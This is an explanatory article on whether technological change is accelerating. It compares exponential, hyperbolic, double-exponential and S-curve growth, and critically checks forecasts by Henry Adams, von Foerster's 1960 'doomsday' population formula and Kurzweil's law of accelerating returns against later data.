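# Accelerating technological change and whether intelligence drives it

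## What accelerating change means and how growth curves differ

Accelerating change is the claim that technological change gets faster over time. The American historian Henry Adams proposed a law of it in 1904, and in 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing, about "the ever accelerating progress of technology". Futurists, physicists and economists have since taken up the idea, often under the name "technological singularity", meaning a time when change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) found nine meanings of the term, including ordinary acceleration, machines that improve themselves, and progress that literally becomes infinite. Many writers mix several of these meanings.

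Much of this writing also combines three claims that need separate evidence: that technological change has sped up, that it will keep speeding up, and that intelligence is the cause. The first can be true and the second false, as happened with world population. It grew at a rising percentage rate for most of recorded history, but according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The third claim needs its own evidence because more people or more energy could speed up invention without making anyone more intelligent. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed that machines able to design better machines would improve in a self-reinforcing run, which he called an "intelligence explosion". Such a run could begin in a world with no history of acceleration, so Sandberg doubts that historical data can support or refute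 the idea.

### Four growth curves

In everyday speech "exponential" means little more than "fast". The mathematical meaning is stricter. Let x be the amount of something, such as people or dollars of output, and x′ the amount it gains per year. The growth rate is x′ divided by x. Exponential growth keeps that rate fixed at some value a:

x′ = a·x, which gives x = x₀·e^(a·t)

Here x₀ is the starting amount and t is the number of years. The doubling time is 0.693/a, so something growing at a steady 1% a year doubles every 69.3 years. The amount added each year increases as x grows, but the percentage growth rate stays constant. Growth is therefore accelerating if measured in units added per year, but not if measured as a percentage.

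A fixed growth rate also needs no interaction between the parts of the system. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, traces this point to the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who made it in 1960: if two populations each grow at 1%, so does the pair. Copying changes that. Once people in one town can take up an improvement made in the other, size itself matters, and the growth rate may rise with it. The simplest equation for this is

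x′ = a·x^(1+b), with b above zero

Dividing by x gives a growth rate of a·x^b, which climbs as x climbs. (Setting b to zero brings back the exponential.) This is hyperbolic growth, and it reaches infinity at a date one can calculate. Divide both sides of the equation by x^(1+b), integrate from the start to time t, and multiply through by b:

x₀^(−b) − x^(−b) = a·b·t

The right side increases by the same amount every year. The left side cannot keep up, because however large x becomes, x^(−b) only shrinks towards zero, and so the left side never exceeds x₀^(−b). The two sides can therefore stay equal only until

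T = x₀^(−b)/(a·b) = 1/(b·g)

where g is the growth rate at the start. Before T arrives, x has passed every finite value.

Take a quantity growing at 1% a year. If the growth is exponential, it is about 2.7 times as large after a century. If the growth rate instead rises in proportion to the quantity's size (b = 1), then T = 1/0.01, and it reaches infinity in 100 years. A stepwise example in *Financial bubbles* (2014) makes the infinity less mysterious. A population starts growing at 2%, and each time it doubles, its growth rate doubles too. The first doubling takes 34.65 years, the next half as long, the next half of that, and an endless run of doublings fits into 69.3 years. (The smooth equation gives 50 years, since there the rate rises during each doubling as well as at the end of it.)

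Johansen and Sornette (2001) point out in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that any positive b, however small, is enough for the curve to reach infinity in a finite time. With b = 0.1 and the same initial growth rate of 1%, it takes 1,000 years. Over a few decades of noisy data, nobody could tell that curve from an exponential.

Hardly anyone believes that a real quantity will become infinite. Johansen and Sornette read the date at which the formula goes to infinity as a sign that the system must change its behaviour before then. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that reaching infinity would require the time for one trip round the feedback loop, in which better technology helps to make better technology, to shrink towards zero. That will not happen if each trip includes building a factory. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity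 May Never Be Near*, adds that many proponents of a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, which has no mathematical singularity (a point where a formula goes to infinity).

Double exponential growth lies between the two. Its growth rate starts at g and itself rises exponentially, at some rate c:

x′ = g·e^(c·t)·x, which gives x = x₀·exp[(g/c)·(e^(c·t) − 1)]

A double exponential outruns any exponential yet stays finite at every date. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) shows that this curve also appears when the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of x instead of to x. A small change to the equation can produce a hyperbolic-style explosion instead. In a pair of equations that Sandberg reports from the roboticist Hans Moravec, a growth rate of 1 + log x gives a double exponential, while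 1 + (log x)² reaches infinity at a finite date. Modest assumptions can also lead to such an explosion. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, knowledge grows at a pace set by the world's computing power. If computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially. But if knowledge raises both the power of each computer and the number of computers, total computing power grows as the square of knowledge, and knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date.

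An S-curve, or logistic curve, has a ceiling K:

x′ = r·x·(1 − x/K)

While x is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve looks exponential. The yearly gain rises until x reaches half of K, then falls. The percentage growth rate falls from the start, so an S-curve accelerates only when growth is measured in units rather than percentages. There are good reasons to expect ceilings. Sandberg notes that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light could reach a volume that grows only with the cube of time, so exponentially growing demand for materials would eventually exceed the supply. Knowledge may be different, though it too would level off if the number of useful facts were finite. A ceiling on one technology need not stop progress in general, and Kurzweil's account relies on a new technology taking over as each old one levels off.

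Every curve in the table starts at 1 and initially grows 1% a year. The S-curve has a ceiling of 3, and the double exponential's growth rate rises exponentially at 1% a year.

| Year | S-curve | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 90 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 99 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 100 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.6 | infinite |
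| 200 | 2.7 | 7.4 | about 595 | no value |

At year 50, an observer with imperfect data would struggle to tell the curves apart. For example, METR, which evaluates AI systems, fitted an exponential to data on the length of tasks they can complete and saw no sign of an inflection point, where growth starts to slow. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) fitted a model based on an S-curve to the same data and forecast a plateau in the near future. That model fit the data more closely than METR's exponential, but it also had more adjustable parameters, which make a close fit easier.

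A logarithmic scale, where each equal step up multiplies the quantity by ten, makes these curves somewhat easier to tell apart. Exponential growth becomes a straight line, an S-curve bends downward, and double exponential and hyperbolic growth bend upward.

### What people measure

Technology has no unit, so anyone who wants to fit these curves has to choose something else to count.

Population and economic output offer the longest numerical series. They can show that human activity as a whole grew at an accelerating pace, but early output estimates depend largely on population estimates, because most people lived near subsistence until about 1800. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE, $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each. Neither series isolates technology. Output also rises when people clear more land or build more of the same machines. Population is a poor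 guide to recent invention because its growth rate has halved since 1968, even as personal computers and the internet spread.

Energy is the most widely applicable measure. The physicist Eric Chaisson uses energy rate density, the energy flowing through each gram of something per second, and Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, credits this measure with putting galaxies, living things and aeroplanes on one scale. Chaisson finds acceleration on that scale but sees no reason to expect a break in history. The measure's weakness is that much good engineering reduces energy use. Walsh cites Koomey's law, under which the computations a machine performs per joule have doubled about every 19 months since the 1950s, and a measure that counts only energy use misses that gain.

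Price-performance means how much a technology does per unit of cost, such as calculations per second per $1,000. It is a precise measure of the technology itself, but it covers only one technology at a time, so rapid gains in computing are no evidence of gains in housing or crop yields. It also leaves out the effort behind the gains. Roodman notes that Moore's law, the doubling of the transistors on a chip about every two years, has grown more expensive to keep up, which a chart of chip performance does not show. A steady doubling time is exponential growth, so such a chart supports acceleration in percentage terms only if the doublings get shorter.

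Lists of dated milestones, such as the first living cells and the printing press, can cover billions of years and include changes in kind that no number captures, but somebody has to choose the entries. Sandberg points out that more information survives about recent times and that recent events seem more dramatic, so entries could cluster near the present even if the true pace had never changed. Some curves are also fitted to very little data. Gerald Hawkins used five data points to predict the dates of future "mindsteps", or shifts in human world view. A hyperbola in a milestone list also does not confirm a hyperbola in population, because a milestone curve describes the gaps between events and a population curve describes the number of people. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) criticises earlier work for treating the two as products of one process.

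### Which intelligence, and on what scale

"Intelligence" is at least as hard to define as "technology". It can mean the ability of one brain, or learned skill, which depends on what other people have already worked out. A child who has been to school can do long division that a gifted Roman could not have done. Some writers mean the total thinking done by all minds, which grows with the number of thinkers, the hours they spend and the speed at which they work. Others mean the problem-solving power of a whole society, including its instruments, libraries and division of labour, which has let some societies put a spacecraft on the moon, something no individual could do.

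The rate of invention and the level of intelligence can change separately. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a society of software minds that spends all its extra computing power on adding inhabitants. Nobody in it gets smarter, yet it may produce more inventions per year. Hutter adds that there seems to be no clear link between how many people take part in a decision and how intelligent the outcome is. Walsh separates skill at a task from the ability to improve one's own skill, and observes that people find it much easier to learn a task than to become better learners. Raw IQ scores rose over the past century, but slowly.

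Whether intelligence grows exponentially also depends on the scale used to measure it. Walsh notes that exponential growth becomes linear if one measures intelligence by its logarithm. Hutter gives the example of a chess program whose score I climbs steadily towards 1, the score for perfect play. There is no explosion on that scale, but 1/(1 − I), which ranks all programs in the same order, grows to infinity. "Twice as intelligent" has no plain meaning until someone supplies a unit that can be added up, as we have when counting people or dollars.

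One remedy is to borrow a unit from outside. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) puts the early model GPT-4 at 4 minutes and calls this external anchoring the method's key idea. The unit gives "doubling" a definite meaning, but it doesn't show that a system with twice the horizon is twice as intelligent or would speed up research twofold.

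### Enabling conditions and drivers

Even with the sense and the scale settled, intelligence could matter to progress as a cause or as an enabling condition, which merely allows the effect. The psychologists Cheng and Novick (1991), in *Causes versus enabling conditions*, studied how people tell the two apart. In their account, people compare how often the effect occurs with and without the factor, within the set of cases they have in mind. Forest fires are more common when lightning strikes, so lightning is a cause. Oxygen is present in every forest, so that comparison is impossible, but oxygen still counts as an enabling condition because fire depends on it in other settings. In a laboratory that normally keeps oxygen out, a leak of oxygen could well be the cause of a fire.

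This is a theory of human judgement, and covariation alone does not prove causation, but the same reasoning applies to technological change. Humans and chimpanzees differ in both individual brain ability and technology, so brain ability is a candidate cause of the technological difference. But if inborn ability was about the same in 1900 as in 8000 BCE, it cannot explain why progress was faster in 1900.

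In the growth equation x′ = a·x^(1+b), let the constant a stand for the ability of the individual brain. Doubling a halves the time x takes to reach infinity, so ability strongly affects the pace of growth. But a never changes, so the growth rate rises only because x does. If b were zero, the growth rate would stay constant.

Learned skill, total thinking and the problem-solving power of whole societies have all increased over the past ten thousand years, so each could drive technological progress. But a society's problem-solving power consists largely of its technology, so calling it the cause of technological progress is nearly the same as saying that technology drives itself.

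Individual ability would become a driver of acceleration if it began to change. In Kendiukhov's model, AI systems improve exponentially while human engineers of fixed intelligence design them. Once the systems design their successors, the designer's intelligence also grows, and growth becomes hyperbolic.

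## Accounts of acceleration from Henry Adams to von Foerster

The early writers on acceleration each chose something measurable, such as coal power, chemical elements, scientific journals or people, and most projected its growth into the future. They disagreed about the cause. Their forecasts are now 60 to 120 years old, and most of them can be checked.

### Henry Adams and coal power

Adams (1904), in *A Law of Acceleration*, measured progress by coal because, he wrote, nineteenth-century society had agreed to do so. By his rough figures, the useful power that the world got from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold increase. Better engines got three or four times as much power from each ton in 1900 as in 1840, so the tonnage needed to grow only 16 to 21 times, doubling every 14 or 15 years.

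Adams's second example was the ocean steamer. In 1905 anyone could pay a small sum to cross the ocean on a steamer with 30,000 horsepower. Adams halved that figure for each earlier decade and arrived at 234 horsepower for 1835, which he considered accurate enough. Because he calculated the 1835 figure from the halving rule, it cannot confirm the rule.

A quantity that doubles every ten years grows exponentially, at a constant rate of about 7% a year. The percentage rate rose only if earlier doublings took longer, and Adams had no data on those. He proposed a doubling period of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century and carried it back to 1400 "to save trouble". He remarked that the exact period mattered little until people admitted the acceleration itself. He also offered a "formula of squares", in which the force of one century multiplied by itself gives the force of the next. A force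 of 2 becomes 4, then 16, 256 and 65,536. This is double exponential growth, because the logarithm doubles at each step, but Adams chose the formula for convenience and said that any other would do as well.

Adams explained the acceleration by comparing the human mind to a comet falling towards the sun. In his account, energy attracts minds as the sun attracts the comet, and they speed up as they approach it. The forces educate the mind, which reacts to them. Adams had seen the number of minds "engaged in pursuing force" rise from a few scores or hundreds in 1838 to many thousands in 1905, all better trained and with instruments that amounted to new senses. He took their number as a measure of how strongly the new power attracted them, whereas most readers today would probably take these researchers to be its cause.

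His figures fit either reading, because coal power and the number of researchers rose together. The gain in power per ton of coal is harder to explain if energy leads, since somebody had to design the better engines. Adams also hinted that inventions speed up one another. Before he was six, he had seen the arrival of the ocean steamer, the railway, the electric telegraph and the daguerreotype (an early photograph), and he never learned which had done the most to speed up the others.

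Adams forecast that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control "unlimited power". Ten more doublings would have multiplied useful power about a thousandfold over the century, but it actually grew by tens of times at most. Adams was more accurate about where new energy would come from. Radium had convinced him that atoms held enormous stores of it, decades before the first nuclear reactor. He also considered that growth might stop. If the mind behaved like a vegetable, he wrote, it must reach its limits. Growth would then follow an S-curve.

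Adams put dates to the idea in a 1909 essay, "The Rule of Phase Applied to History". He proposed that the length of each phase of history, in years, is the square root of the length of the previous one. If a mechanical phase ran for 300 years from 1600, an electrical phase of about 17 years follows, then a last phase of about four years, and thought reaches its limit in 1921. Lengthening the mechanical phase by a century moves the end to about 2025. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) quote Adams's description of the pace of progress by that date as "a straight line to infinity".

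Both dates have passed without any such event, and the rule is faulty because its results depend on the unit of time. 300 years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the electrical phase would last five years instead of 17. In years, repeated square roots approach 1, so after a few steps every phase lasts about a year, and the rule does not lead to infinity.

### Fuller, von Neumann and Price

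Buckminster Fuller, an American designer and inventor, looked at what people got out of energy and materials rather than how much they used. In 1938 he coined the word "ephemeralization" for doing more with less. Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* explains why ephemeralization could speed up. Competition favours whoever achieves more with the same resources, so efficiency tends to rise. Higher efficiency makes new ideas easier to develop, test and communicate, and frees time and energy for research, which speeds up further gains.

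Heylighen's most dramatic example is communication. A letter of 10,000 bytes that spends a month on horseback travels at about 0.03 bits per second. The telegraph managed about 3, and the best optical cables carry billions, a gain of about 100 billion times in 200 years. The comparison overstates the gain because it sets a single letter against the full capacity of a cable. A rider carrying a thousand such letters moved about 30 bits per second, ten times the telegraph's rate, so the telegraph's improvement was in delay rather than capacity.

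Fuller offered a chart of the discovery of the chemical elements, published in 1946, as evidence that the growth of knowledge was accelerating. Elements are easy to count, but fewer than a hundred occur naturally in any quantity, and chemists had already found or made 96 by the time of the chart. Seventy years later the list had reached 118, so discovery had slowed to about one element every three years, even though chemistry as a whole kept advancing. In *Critical Path* (1981), Fuller estimated that all human knowledge took about 1,500 years from the year 1 to double, then 250 years to double again, then 150. These figures are guesses, because he had no unit for measuring knowledge.

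The best-known remark from this period comes from a tribute to von Neumann that Ulam wrote in 1958, the year after von Neumann's death. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about how technology and the way people live were changing ever faster. This made humanity appear to be nearing "some essential singularity", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The wording is Ulam's, and he gave no measurements, curve, cause or date, so there is no forecast to check. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function takes almost every possible value, whereas a hyperbola simply grows without limit. The remark is too brief to tell whether either man meant the term technically.

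Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, measured the growth of science and treated it as exponential. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) and earlier work, he found that the number of scientific journals founded since 1665 had grown tenfold about every 50 years, doubling about every 15. The number of scientists had grown at a similar pace.

Price's best-known figure is that 80 to 90% of all the scientists who have ever lived are alive now. This follows from the doubling time. If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years and each lives for 45 years after entering the profession, three doublings fit into those 45 years, so seven-eighths of all the scientists who have ever lived are alive at any moment. Price saw that the figure would have been just as true two centuries earlier, though people often quote it as a sign of how unusual the present is. It reflects a steady percentage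 growth rate, so it isn't evidence of acceleration in the stronger sense.

Price also argued that the growth had to end. The number of scientists was growing faster than the population, and would exceed it after another century at the same rate. He therefore expected growth to follow an S-curve, with science already near the bend. The number of published papers has kept growing since, so the levelling off is at best incomplete. His argument limits the number of human scientists but not how much each of them can discover.

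### Von Foerster's population formula

The most precise forecast came from Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot at the University of Illinois, who published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science* on 4 November 1960.

Biologists usually assume that a population's growth rate falls as its numbers rise, because its members compete for food and space. Fruit flies in a milk bottle follow an S-curve for this reason. Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed that a species able to communicate could do the opposite. If people share what they know and coordinate, they come to act like a single player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition may play better. The growth rate then rises with the population N:

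growth rate = a₀·N^(1/k)

This is the hyperbolic equation with b = 1/k. Its solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where t is the date in years and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. The team collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, discarded sources that merely copied one another, and found the values of K, k and t₀ that fitted best:

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

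The typical error was about 7%. Because k is so close to 1, the formula implies that each doubling takes about half the time left until t₀. In 1960 that was 34 years, and by 2016 it would have been five and a half.

The fraction .87 puts t₀ in mid-November, but the margin of error was 5.5 years either way. The exact day was von Foerster's birthday, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*) that it was a joke.

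Von Foerster and his colleagues also tested how stable the date was. They calculated that, with the population evidence of his own time, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This is less impressive than it sounds, because nobody counted the world's people in Charlemagne's day and the early part of the series consists of modern reconstructions. The formula also fails for the distant past. It puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, which they noted was far older than any estimate of the age of the universe.

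The table compares the formula's values for the middle of each year with the U.S. Census Bureau's *Total World Population*. The last row uses the July 2026 projection from the Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Census Bureau (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 1995 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
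| 2010 | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| 2026 | about 480 | 8.2 |

The United Nations' current estimate is slightly higher, at 8.3 billion according to BRF's *Weltbevölkerungstag*, a Belgian news report from July 2026.

For three decades, then, the formula's figures were too low. World population fell below the curve between 1990 and 1995, which agrees with the date of about 1993 that the historian Alan MacEachern gave to Gibbs. The growth rate fell below the formula's rate earlier, in the 1970s. Population grew by about 2.0% a year in the 1960s, when the formula implied 1.6%, but by 1.8% against 1.9% in the 1970s and 1.7% against 2.4% in the 1980s. Fast growth in the 1960s had put population so far above the curve that anyone who watched only the total would have noticed the change some 15 years late. *Growing or shrinking?* (Foxen, 2024) reports that the UN now expects population to peak at around 10.3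 billion in the mid-2080s.

Von Foerster may not have believed the forecast. *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, Time's report on the paper when it came out, stated that he did not expect an infinite population and wanted to draw attention to where accelerating growth leads. Luis Rocha, a complexity scientist who discussed the paper with him, similarly calls it tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). Rocha takes its larger point to be that past data cannot predict systems that regulate themselves. The archives do not fully settle the matter. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) recounts that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character when he defended the paper against critics.

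The forecast was conditional on population continuing to grow as it had for two thousand years. Von Foerster and his coauthors wanted people to prevent that growth, and called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady. They calculated that the birth rate would have to fall by about half. The global birth rate is now roughly half its 1960 level, according to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026). This happened without a worldwide control mechanism. Cohen's explanation is that people chose to have fewer children.

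In the model, a larger population copes better with nature, and this raises its growth rate. When births fell, coping better no longer led to faster population growth. The fall in births leaves open whether larger groups invent more. Economists later expressed that idea in equations that treat technology separately from population.

The paper was also less definite about cause and effect than its formula suggests. It stated that people had always developed the technology to feed themselves, or else had always produced the population that their technological tasks required. In the first account, technology keeps up with a growing population, and in the second, the needs of technology determine the population's size. A close fit between the formula and the population estimates can't show which account is right, because the fit includes no measure of technology.

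### Whether every generation feels this way

A sceptic could reply to all these writers that people have always thought their own times unusually fast. Adams himself wrote that in every age man had complained that Nature "hurried and hustled him". In 1910 the architect Daniel Burnham told a town planning conference in London that the pace of development had "immensely accelerated" within 50 years. Shendruk collected about 280 dated predictions of doomsday, from 66–70 CE onwards, including von Foerster's. She concludes that they are poor guides to the future but good records of what worried people at the time.

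The feeling is less universal than this objection requires. Adams also recalled that for two generations people had followed the economist John Stuart Mill in expecting a stationary period after the burst of new power. He wrote that scientists of the 1850s assumed the acceleration could not last.

Each generation could also be right that it has seen more change than all its ancestors, even if the percentage growth rate is constant. When something doubles steadily, each doubling adds about as much as all of earlier history. If a total grows from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, the last step adds 4, which is as much as existed before it. So the feeling of being hurried is poor evidence that the growth rate is rising, and the fact that earlier people felt it too is equally poor evidence that it isn't.

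Counting things avoids relying on feelings, but somebody still has to choose what to count. Adams chose coal power at the end of a century that ran on coal, and von Foerster chose population when fear of overcrowding was widespread. Anyone who picks whatever is growing fastest at the time will find a curve that steepens towards the present, and later lists of milestones have a similar problem. Readers can correct for this by following the same series past the point where the writer stopped. Population is the clearest case. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Annual World Population Growth Slowing, Projected to Soon Slip Below 1%* (2019) confirms that people in the early 1960s were right that the world's population had never grown so fast. Anyone who expected the rate to keep rising was wrong.

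## Kurzweil's view that technology speeds up its own development

While population growth was slowing, computing was getting cheaper at a rising rate. Moore's law covers only part of that history, because it counts transistors on a chip and the first chips date from about 1958. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec extended the trend back to the mechanical calculators of 1900 by plotting speed per dollar, which can be measured for any calculating machine. By 1940 these machines had become a thousand times faster than calculation by hand, and between 1940 and 1980 the computation available at a given cost rose a millionfold. A thousandfold gain is ten doublings, so the doubling time was about four years in the first period and two in the second. It fell to 18 months in the 1980s and to about a year in the late 1990s.

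This curve bends upward on a logarithmic scale, so growth was faster than exponential. But the acceleration wasn't steady. In *Power and Presence* (1998), Moravec's chart of 150 machines shows a constant doubling time of two years through the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s, so growth in those decades was only exponential.

Moravec gave two reasons for the speed-up. The first was that computers had begun to help design computers. In the 1980s workstations replaced chip designers' drafting boards, and the time needed to bring out a new generation of machines fell from two years to less than nine months. The second was that the industry invested heavily in solutions that had sat in research laboratories for years, after experienced engineers warned in the mid-1970s that chips were close to their physical limits.

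### The law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built reading machines for the blind and early speech recognition software, turned this history into a general law. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argues that evolution speeds up because the methods produced at one stage create the next. He considers technology a continuation of biological evolution. DNA allowed faster biological "experiments", and computer-aided design lets engineers develop the next computers sooner.

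In the law's second feedback loop, people put more resources into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and Kurzweil holds that this makes the growth rate itself grow exponentially. He also accepts that each method's progress follows an S-curve, and that a new method takes over when the curve flattens. In computing he counts five methods: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits, and in 2001 he expected it to end by 2019.

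Kurzweil usually criticizes other forecasters for assuming that the present pace will continue. His best example is the human genome. In 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, so a plan to finish in 15 years looked absurd to many of them. But if the amount transcribed doubles every year, transcription finishes during the fourteenth year. The project finished slightly early. This example is an argument for taking exponential growth seriously, and it requires only a fixed doubling time.

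Kurzweil's evidence for acceleration in the stronger sense, in which the doubling time itself shrinks, is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Their speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year. The critic Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil had chosen points to fit the curve. In *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil replied that adding more machines to the chart only makes the trend clearer, and asked whether any device from 1901 could compete with one from 2001. None could, which shows that growth was enormous but not that the doubling time shrank. Any estimate of whether it shrank depends heavily on the few machines from before 1940. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, a study of improvements in storage, transmission and processing,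 provides some independent support, with data reaching back to punch cards and mechanical calculators.

### The equations

Kurzweil's 2001 essay includes a small mathematical model. V is the power of computers, in calculations per second per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build them. Power is proportional to knowledge:

V = C₁·W

Knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power, so W is C₂ times the sum of V over all the years so far. Each year therefore adds C₂·V to it. Putting the first equation into the second gives

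W′ = C₁·C₂·W

This is exponential growth at the rate C₁·C₂. Better computers help people build better computers, and yet the doubling time stays the same. (A sum that starts at zero would also stay at zero, so the model needs some initial knowledge, W₀.)

To make the doubling time shrink, Kurzweil adds N, the money spent on computing, and assumes that it grows exponentially at a rate k. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to N times V. If c is the growth rate of knowledge at the start, then

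W′ = c·e^(k·t)·W

The essay's printed solution has the form (C^(a·t))^(b·t), which Kurzweil calls a double exponential. It is a different curve. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the formula equals C^(a·b·t²), with t squared in the exponent. Its growth rate would rise by the same amount every year instead of by the same percentage. The correct solution is the standard double exponential:

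W = W₀·exp[(c/k)·(e^(k·t) − 1)]

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book, prints a solution of the right form.

In the corrected model, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to spending. The doubling time stops shrinking if spending levels off and lengthens if spending falls. All of the acceleration comes from spending, which grows independently of V. In Kurzweil's verbal description, however, success attracts money. If the model followed that description literally and spending rose in proportion to knowledge, W′ would be proportional to W² and growth would be hyperbolic, as in the equations for Vinge's singularity.

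In the appendix, Kurzweil acknowledges that such equations reach infinity and rejects them. He finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and thinks the data fit a double exponential. In a 2006 reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, he explained that his "singularity" refers to the event horizon around a black hole, past which outsiders can hardly see, not to a point of infinity.

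He offers a second route to the double exponential that does not depend on spending. It uses the same growth rate as one of Moravec's equations, 1 + log W, where the logarithm represents a network effect. Kurzweil reasons that each user's benefit from a network grows with the logarithm of its size, so a network of n users is worth about n·log n. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed n², which would make the growth hyperbolic. On this route, whether the curve stays finite or reaches infinity therefore depends on how one estimates the value of a network.

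We can roughly check the spending version. If the doubling time fell from three years to one, the growth rate tripled, so spending on computing should have tripled too. But in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes an industry that went from a handful of projects in the 1940s to revenues of more than $1 trillion a year, so spending rose far more than threefold. A dollar of spending must have bought much less growth in 2000 than in 1945, and the model has no term for this decline. The decline agrees with later evidence that sustaining Moore's law took more and more research.

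### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most quoted claim is that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The claim follows from his assumption that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and his main evidence for that assumption is a chart of historical milestones.

Call the rate in 2000 one year of progress per year. By 2010 the rate is 2, by 2020 it is 4, and by 2100 it is 1,024. If each decade gets credit for its final rate, the total is

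10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

Crediting each decade with its final rate overstates the total, because the rate reaches that level only at the end of the decade. If the rate doubles smoothly, the total is (10/ln 2) × 1,023, or about 14,800 years of progress. Kurzweil does seem to have used final rates, because they also give exactly his figure of 25 years for a century of progress: 20 years' worth in the first decade, 40 in the second and 40 in the next five years. Smooth doubling gives 67 years of progress in that time and doesn't reach a full century until about 2030.

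The error is minor compared with the claim itself. Either way, the twenty-first century gets 1,024 times as much progress as the twentieth, since ten doublings separate them. Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, objects that the reasoning becomes absurd if taken literally. Kurzweil had written that 20 years' worth of progress would take 14 years after 2000, and the next 20 years' worth only seven. If the time kept halving, the intervals would add up to 28 years and progress would become infinite in 2028. But a rate that doubles every decade doesn't imply this. The next two intervals would be about 4.7 and 3.5 years, and later ones would shrink more and more slowly, so that their sum has no limit.

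The more serious weakness is that there is no agreed way to measure a "year of progress", so nobody in 2026 can tell whether the world has just had 67 years' worth or 25. Kurzweil did apply the idea to economic growth, which can be measured. His 2001 essay forecast that the economy's underlying growth rate would keep doubling about every decade. Starting from the official US "speed limit" of 3.5% a year, which he was arguing against, two doublings would have brought growth to around 14% by 2020. American growth since 2000 has averaged a little over 2% a year.

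### The computing curve and the price of hardware

The same essay gives a formula that Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth-century machines. Calculations per second per $1,000 equal

10^(6·(20.4/6)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The table shows what it implies.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 14 months |
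| 2026 | about 10^17 | 11 months |
| 2045 | about 2 × 10^24 | 8 months |

The formula's values after 2000 are forecasts, and hardware has fallen well short of them. For 2023, the formula gives a price-performance of about 10^16. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, the figure in Kurzweil's own data for that year was around 10^14, a hundred times lower. Growth from 2.5 billion in 2000 to 10^14 in 2023 is about 15 doublings, or one every 18 months. Price-performance kept growing exponentially, but more slowly than in the late 1990s.

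The gap has since widened. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics processor that went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, does about 105 trillion calculations per second at standard precision. That is roughly 5 × 10^13 per $1,000, a level the curve had reached by 2016 and some 2,000 times below its value for 2026. AI programs can often use much less precise arithmetic. Counting the chip's fastest four-bit operations raises the figure to about 1.7 × 10^15, still some 65 times below the curve. Inflation since 2000 explains only about a factor of two of the gap.

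*super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* adds one point to Kurzweil's plot, AMD's RX 7600 graphics processor from 2023, and finds that the trend has continued "essentially unabated". At its launch price of $269, that chip does about 8 × 10^13 calculations per second per $1,000, less than a hundredth of what the formula gives for that year. The disagreement comes from the plot's vertical scale. The data rise by 19 powers of ten between 1900 and 2023, so a point that is two powers of ten too low still looks close to the line.

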